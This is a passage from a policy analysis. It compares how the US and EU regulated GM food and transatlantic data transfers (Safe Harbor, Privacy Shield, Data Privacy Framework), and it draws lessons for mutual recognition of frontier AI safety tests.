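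- When it thinks it has enough evidence, it sends a summary of its safety assessment. This covers the added genes, what they produce, possible toxins and allergens, and how the food compares with the ordinary variety.
- Within four weeks, the official in charge asks a team of scientists whether the developer has missed anything. They may request more information or a meeting.
- Once officials have no more questions, they send a letter saying so. It reminds the developer that it remains legally responsible for the food.

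Officials do not comprehensively review the developer's data. Developers can legally skip the consultation, but few seem to have done so, and the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* describes participation as routine. One likely reason is that the FDA can seize unsafe food, ask a court to stop its sale, or seek prosecution of the seller. Apart from export controls, the federal government has no comparable power to support its voluntary review of AI models.

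The EU has required approval for GM crops since the early 1990s. Under a 2003 food law, a company applies through a national authority and supplies its safety studies and a method for detecting the crop. The European Food Safety Authority, a scientific agency, then assesses the risks. It aims to finish within six months, not counting time spent waiting for extra data it has requested. The European Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it. They rarely reach the large majority needed to accept or reject a GM food, so the Commission usually decides, and it usually approves. *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* (Sørensen, 2026), written for a patent firm with clients in the industry, describes approval as slow and costly.

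| | FDA consultation | EU authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | No | Yes, before sale |
| What do officials examine? | The developer's summary | The developer's studies |
| Who decides whether the food goes on sale? | The developer | The Commission, after the member states vote |
| What does the company receive? | A letter saying the FDA has no more questions | A renewable authorisation for ten years |

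### Where American law requires approval

The contrast is smaller for crops than for food. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the compulsory powers two other agencies then had. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) controlled field trials and decided when a developer could grow a crop without supervision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated any pesticide that a plant produced. The developer of a maize plant that made its own insecticide therefore had to satisfy both agencies before farmers could plant it commercially.

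USDA and the EPA both fined companies. In 2007 the Scotts Company agreed to pay $500,000, the legal maximum, over its trials of a GM grass. But USDA inspected only some trial sites, and the EPA left inspections to the states, which gave them little priority. Developers reported most violations themselves. The EU's AI Office similarly depends on self-reporting.

In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory for food as well. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit their data at least 120 days before sale. The agency knew of no new evidence that foods already on the market were unsafe, but it expected later products to raise more complex questions. People at its public meetings had also doubted that companies would keep consulting it voluntarily. The campaign group Environmental Defense called the proposal weak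 because it required companies only to consult the agency.

By July 2008 the FDA had not finalised the rule. Officials told GAO that the rule might no longer be needed, since the voluntary process was working well, with 72 consultations completed. The FDA still calls the process voluntary. Good participation had weakened the case for a legal duty, and the same could happen with AI testing, even though a duty matters most for companies that would not volunteer.

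### The European halt and the trade case

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and the summer of 2003, though it never formally adopted a halt. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental treaties, the halt resulted from acts and omissions by five member states, the European Commission or both. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to wait for stricter rules.

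The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed the next day. Their main argument rested on the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health, which requires governments to base their measures on science and complete approvals without undue delay. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American trade office's record of the case, summarises the panel's report of September 2006:

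- The EU had applied a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003, although it denied this to the panel. The halt had caused undue delay and so broke the agreement.
- The EU had also unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint.
- Some member states had banned crops that the EU had already approved, without adequate risk assessments. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* counts nine such bans in six countries, including France and Germany.

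The panel ruled against the delays and the national bans, but did not examine whether the EU could require authorisation before sale. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, nobody questioned the EU's right to consider the risks. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the panel also did not decide whether GM products are safe or differ from conventional ones. An article carried by Our World Is Not for Sale adds that the panel declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

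The ruling changed little. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, and its officials thought the ruling had little bearing on their system, according to a trade report reprinted in Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate, but both sides agreed the next month to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the dispute as pending. The case suggests that a government can lose a trade dispute over its delays and still keep its law, but it is not a direct precedent for a challenge to the AI Act because the agreement on food and plant health does not cover software.

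### The Cartagena Protocol

Governments also negotiated a treaty on GM organisms, the Cartagena Protocol. They adopted it in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. The importing country must receive notice and give its consent before the first shipment of GM seeds or other living GM organisms meant for release into the environment. The rules are looser for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. Governments share their decisions on such crops through a common database, and importing countries apply their own laws. A country may refuse an import even when the science on its risks is uncertain.

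The United States cannot join the protocol because only members of the Convention on Biological Diversity can. President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it. American negotiators had also sided with other grain exporters against strict rules on commodities, so the United States might not have joined the protocol even if the Senate had approved the convention.

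The United States loses little by staying out of the Cartagena Protocol. Members may still buy American grain, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. American exporters must comply with each importing country's law whether or not the United States joins. The protocol also had little effect on the trade dispute, because the panel held that it did not have to consider the protocol when some parties to the dispute had not joined.

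### What mismatched approvals cost

In August 2006 the USDA announced that traces of an unapproved GM rice developed by the German company Bayer had mixed with ordinary American rice. Several leading importers banned some American rice or demanded new tests, which threatened a $1.3 billion export market. American regulators said the traces were safe, and the variety closely resembled GM material they had already reviewed. But this did not satisfy countries that had not approved the rice themselves.

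GAO cites an environmental group's estimate that this incident and a related one cost between $741 million and $1.285 billion worldwide. The group had reason to estimate high, but Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American growers up to $750 million. A rice industry representative told GAO that food assessments should be mandatory and that notification before marketing would have reduced the losses. Exporters can therefore have a commercial interest in stricter rules at home.

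A crop can cause similar losses when one country approves it before another. The Swiss company Syngenta won American approval for a GM maize called Viptera in 2010 and sold the seed to farmers while China was still reviewing it. In November 2013 China began turning away American shipments that contained traces of Viptera, and did not approve the maize until December 2014. The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade group, estimated the losses at between $1 billion and $2.9 billion. Maize prices were already falling after a record harvest, so it is hard to say how much of the loss China's refusals caused. Syngenta later agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle claims by farmers and others.

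Governments can reduce these costs without adopting the same safety rules. Since 2011, the EU has allowed animal feed to contain traces, up to 0.1%, of certain GM crops that other countries have approved but the EU is still reviewing.

### Why neither side moved

American GM soya arrived in Europe in 1996, when many shoppers had good reason to doubt what regulators told them about food. Earlier that year, in March, British ministers had admitted after years of official reassurance that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Americans had not had a comparable scandal, but many were uneasy about GM food too. The FDA received more than 35,000 written comments after announcing its public meetings of 1999, and acknowledged concern about its approach.

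Organised interests reinforced the difference. By 2008, 92% of the soybeans and 80% of the maize that American farmers planted were GM varieties, and the industry association BIO said it was confident in the existing system. American farmers grew GM crops on 171.7 million acres in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2013). Few European farmers grew GM crops, so few stood to lose from strict rules, while organic producers and some retailers could use the absence of GM ingredients as a selling point. But industry pressure does not fully explain the difference, because an association of American food manufacturers wanted compulsory safety assessments and did not get them.

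The split probably lasted mainly because traders could keep GM and non-GM crops apart. They can store and ship non-GM soya separately for European food companies, at extra cost, while European livestock farmers buy authorised GM soya for feed. Keeping a separate supply was cheaper than giving up GM crops everywhere, so the European rules did not spread to most American farms.

Crop separation sometimes failed. In 2000, testers found traces of StarLink, a GM maize that the EPA had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells and other foods. Economists estimated that maize producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. The EPA stopped approving GM crops for feed alone.

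The split also affected other countries. The United States told the WTO panel that the European halt had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The United States was arguing its own case, but countries that export food to Europe did have a reason to avoid crops that Europe might refuse.

### The 2026 law on gene editing

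The EU has recently relaxed its rules for some plants made with newer methods. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) now creates two categories, which The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* describes:

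- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plants like conventional ones, although seed bags must carry a label.
- NGT-2 plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may ban their cultivation.

The law took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). It only partly narrows the gap with the United States, because verification is compulsory in the EU, while the FDA offers developers of gene-edited plants a voluntary meeting or consultation.

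Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1. These are the most common traits in American GM crops, so the new law does little for the crops behind the original dispute. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route to market.

A coalition of 30 European farm and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Support from European industry probably did more to change the rules than the WTO ruling, which was almost 20 years old when Parliament voted.

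### Keeping a model out

A developer can withhold an online AI model from a country more easily than a merchant can keep GM grain separate from other grain, so governments could keep different rules on releasing models for as long as they have on GM food.

Keeping a product out protects a country less with AI than with GM food. The EU could tolerate the American approach to GM food for decades because it could control what Europeans ate and planted, but it cannot control how people abroad use or test frontier models.

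## Personal data: self-certification as a bridge to binding law

The EU and the United States have also disagreed about privacy law since the 1990s, but in 2000 they found a way for American companies to meet European rules without an American privacy statute.

A European directive that took effect in October 1998 generally allowed companies to send personal data abroad only to countries with "adequate" protection. The United States had privacy laws for particular sectors and otherwise relied on self-regulation. An American hotel chain therefore could not be sure it was allowed to send its European guests' records to its own headquarters. Contracts between sender and recipient could sometimes solve the problem, but often needed official approval.

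### How a promise became enforceable

The solution was an arrangement called Safe Harbor. The US Commerce Department published seven privacy principles, and the EU accepted that companies following them gave adequate protection. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* (2000) sets out the procedure:

1. The company published a privacy policy that declared its adherence to the principles. It had to tell people why it collected their data, let them refuse some uses, keep the data secure and let people see and correct their records.
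2. A corporate officer sent the Commerce Department a letter certifying this. The letter described the European data involved and named an independent body for complaints and an American agency with power over the company.
3. The department added the company to a public list. The company could receive European data from the day it certified itself, and had to renew the certification every year.
4. Each year the company confirmed that its practices matched its policy. It could check this itself or hire an outside reviewer.
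5. If the company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against it.

No company had to join. The FTC's power came from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce but does not mention privacy. In 1998 the agency's chairman had told the European Commission that he could do little about a company that had made no misleading statement about its use of data. A company that publicly promised to follow the principles and did not had deceived people, so the FTC could act against it.

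A company could leave Safe Harbor, but it had to keep applying its principles to data it had received while it was a member. A developer that withdraws from an AI safety pledge has no comparable duty for models it has already released.

The penalties were weak at first. The FTC could order a company to stop, but it could generally impose a fine only if the company disobeyed that order, of up to $11,000 for each day the violation continued. Banks and telephone companies could not join because the FTC had no authority over them.

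### How many companies kept the promise

The most detailed evidence comes from Galexia, an Australian consultancy. Its researchers downloaded the official list on 17 October 2008 and spent four weeks checking the companies' certifications and websites (Connolly 2008, *The US Safe Harbor*). They tested only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
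|---|---|---|
| Entries on the official list | | 1,597 |
| Duplicates, companies with no European data, and lapsed members | 488 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy out of reach or without any mention of Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| No information on who would settle complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive for ordinary people | 107 | 539 |
| False or outdated claims about private privacy programmes | 34 | 505 |
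| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seals or false claims of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Fewer than a third of the 1,109 current members passed. Some had chosen arbitrators who charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

The researchers read companies' policies but did not inspect how they handled personal data, so these figures do not show that two-thirds of members misused it. But a company that hid its policy or named no complaints body made any misuse hard to detect. The 348 that passed might still have failed on the other six principles.

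In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, a 2013 update for the European Parliament, Connolly found some improvement. More than 90% of members now had a public privacy policy, but over 30% still did not say who would settle complaints. The number of false membership claims had risen to 427. Membership had also grown, and Connolly estimated that one in seven public claims of membership was false. The European Commission's estimate that year was about 10%, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU gives US Safe Harbor another chance*.

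The scheme also had defenders. Company executives told the Future of Privacy Forum (2013), an industry-backed think tank, that they complied largely because they feared FTC enforcement and damage to their reputations. The executives who agreed to be interviewed were probably more careful about compliance than most. The European Commission's *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (2013) concluded that most members applied the principles, but that those that did not gained an advantage over European competitors.

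The FTC was slow to use its power. Connolly found no sign of action against false claims before the 2008 study. In 2009 the agency brought cases against six small companies and imposed no real sanctions. It had brought only 10 Safe Harbor cases by late 2013, when the European Commission publicly criticised the scheme's enforcement. The total eventually reached 39, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*, so about three-quarters of the cases came after that criticism. European pressure probably helped, since the Commission could have withdrawn its approval.

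Most cases were simple. Under Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, the FTC had brought 27 cases by January 2020. The six it settled that month all concerned companies that had never completed certification or had let it lapse (Willkie (2020)). An official can find such cases by comparing a company's website with the list of certified companies, but finding out what a company does with its data takes an investigation.

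The FTC did bring some harder cases, which it described in a letter to the European Commission (FTC 2023). It accused Flo, a fertility-tracking app, of passing users' health information to analytics companies after promising to keep it private. In 2022 it obtained $150 million from Twitter, but Twitter had violated an earlier FTC order. The FTC also included breaches of Privacy Shield's principles in the Twitter case, although the European Court of Justice had already struck the framework down. American law made a company's promise to follow those principles enforceable whether or not Europe still recognised the framework.

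The FTC still pursues companies over broken privacy promises. In March 2026 it proposed a settlement with the dating service OkCupid over claims that it had violated its privacy policy by sharing users' personal information with an unrelated AI company. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier settlements, this one requires no ongoing compliance programme.

### Why the court struck down two agreements

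Companies could depart from the Safe Harbor principles as far as necessary "to meet national security, public interest, or law enforcement requirements". In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Connolly found that only 1 or 2% of members mentioned the national security exception in their policies. A European who suspected surveillance would have had to complain to whatever body the company had chosen, which might be a trade association for direct marketers.

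Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the cases that ended Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the court struck down both agreements because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Privacy Shield had added an ombudsperson in the State Department to hear complaints about surveillance, but the court found that the official was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

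A company could follow every principle and still have to hand over data when an intelligence agency lawfully demanded it. Its European customers had no effective way to challenge this, and the company could not give them one.

The rulings did not reject self-certification itself. In 2015 the court said a country could rely on it if officials could effectively detect and punish violations. Safe Harbor was poorly enforced, so it might have been vulnerable even without the surveillance problem.

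Data kept crossing the Atlantic after both rulings. Companies could still use contract terms approved by the European Commission, though *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) describes the alternatives as more costly and less flexible. The rulings also led Washington to offer stronger safeguards each time it negotiated a replacement. But Congress did not pass a general privacy law in the 15 years that Safe Harbor lasted, so self-certification was more a substitute for binding law than a bridge to it.

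### The third agreement

The European Commission approved the current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Companies still certify themselves and the FTC still enforces their promises. The main changes concern the American government. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, limits intelligence agencies' access to personal data. It also provides for a Data Protection Review Court, which can order a remedy when an agency has handled a European's data unlawfully.

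Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the framework in a personal capacity. His main arguments were that the review court is not independent and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025.

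Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the United States is among the other parties (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Scott reported in May that the judges were not expected to hear arguments before the end of 2026 (*The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 19 November, when the framework had more than 3,700 participants.

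The General Court's ruling offers limited reassurance. EU courts judge a decision on the facts when it was adopted, in this case July 2023, and the American government has since changed two of the bodies the framework relies on.

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the new complaints system works. Satish notes that this left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could remove FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. The European Commission had referred to the FTC's independence, and to limits on a president's power to dismiss commissioners, when it approved the framework. In July the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review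 the framework.

Officials on both sides replied that little had changed. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, said the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Both have a reason to defend an agreement they manage, but Greenstein is right that the FTC has kept its legal powers. The greater worry is that a president could now press commissioners to leave a favoured company alone. Schrems is preparing a new challenge on related grounds.

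A president could also revoke the executive order. Trump has not done so, and his officials defend the framework, perhaps because so many American companies depend on it. Greenstein has pointed out that much of the $9.8 trillion transatlantic economic relationship relies on data transfers. That commercial interest protects the order more than its legal form does, but that protection would weaken if the White House came to see the limits on surveillance as a security threat.

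### What recognition of AI tests would need

Recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's rules, tests or certificates as good enough for its own purposes. If the EU's AI Office wanted to accept an American test of a frontier model so that the developer need not repeat it in Europe, it would first need access to the standard behind the test. Safe Harbor met this condition because anyone could compare a company's policy with the published principles. The Illinois audit law and the EU's code of practice are also public, but the White House review framework is not.

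Self-certification also requires someone who can punish false claims. Section 5 of the FTC Act isn't limited to privacy, so the FTC could plausibly act if a company that signed the White House Accord falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls. The FTC would have a weaker case if the audit took place but was lax, because the accord sets no standard for audits. Precise promises are easier to enforce, but companies may avoid making them for that reason.

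Safe Harbor's experience suggests that someone should also check companies' claims before anyone relies on them. The Commerce Department listed companies whose policies nobody could find, and the FTC did not make up for this later. There are perhaps one or two dozen frontier AI developers, compared with thousands of companies in Safe Harbor, so an authority could examine every developer each year. But Galexia's researchers needed only web browsers to find violations, while checking a developer's test of whether its model can help with biological weapons requires expertise and access to the model.

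The hardest condition to meet may again concern the US government's conduct. A developer that sincerely promised to give the UK's AI Security Institute access could not have prevented the June export-control order or the White House's September request to withhold new models. An agreement on recognition would therefore need a commitment from the US government that outlasts one president, such as a promise not to interrupt allied testers' access, or to give them notice and reasons before doing so.

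American companies also had a stronger reason to join Safe Harbor than developers would have to join a similar scheme for AI tests. European law restricted data transfers, and certification removed that obstacle. A developer that sells a model in Europe must comply with the AI Act in any case, so recognition would only save it from repeating some tests. The EU could make the offer more attractive by promising quicker answers or fewer requests for information, as it already does for companies that sign its code.

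Punishment after the fact is less useful for AI than for privacy. When Flo shared health data, the FTC could order the company to tell users and have the recipients destroy the data. The FTC could not undo a cyberattack or recover an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded. Recognition would be safest for tests that finish early enough before release for the AI Office to question the results.

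An AI agreement might be easier to defend in court than the privacy agreements were. The Court of Justice struck those down because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and requires protection abroad to be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. An agreement to accept another country's safety tests might not have to meet that standard. If it didn't, it would be less likely to be struck down, but European negotiators would lose the threat of a court ruling, which helped them win better safeguards from the United States in 2016 and 2023.
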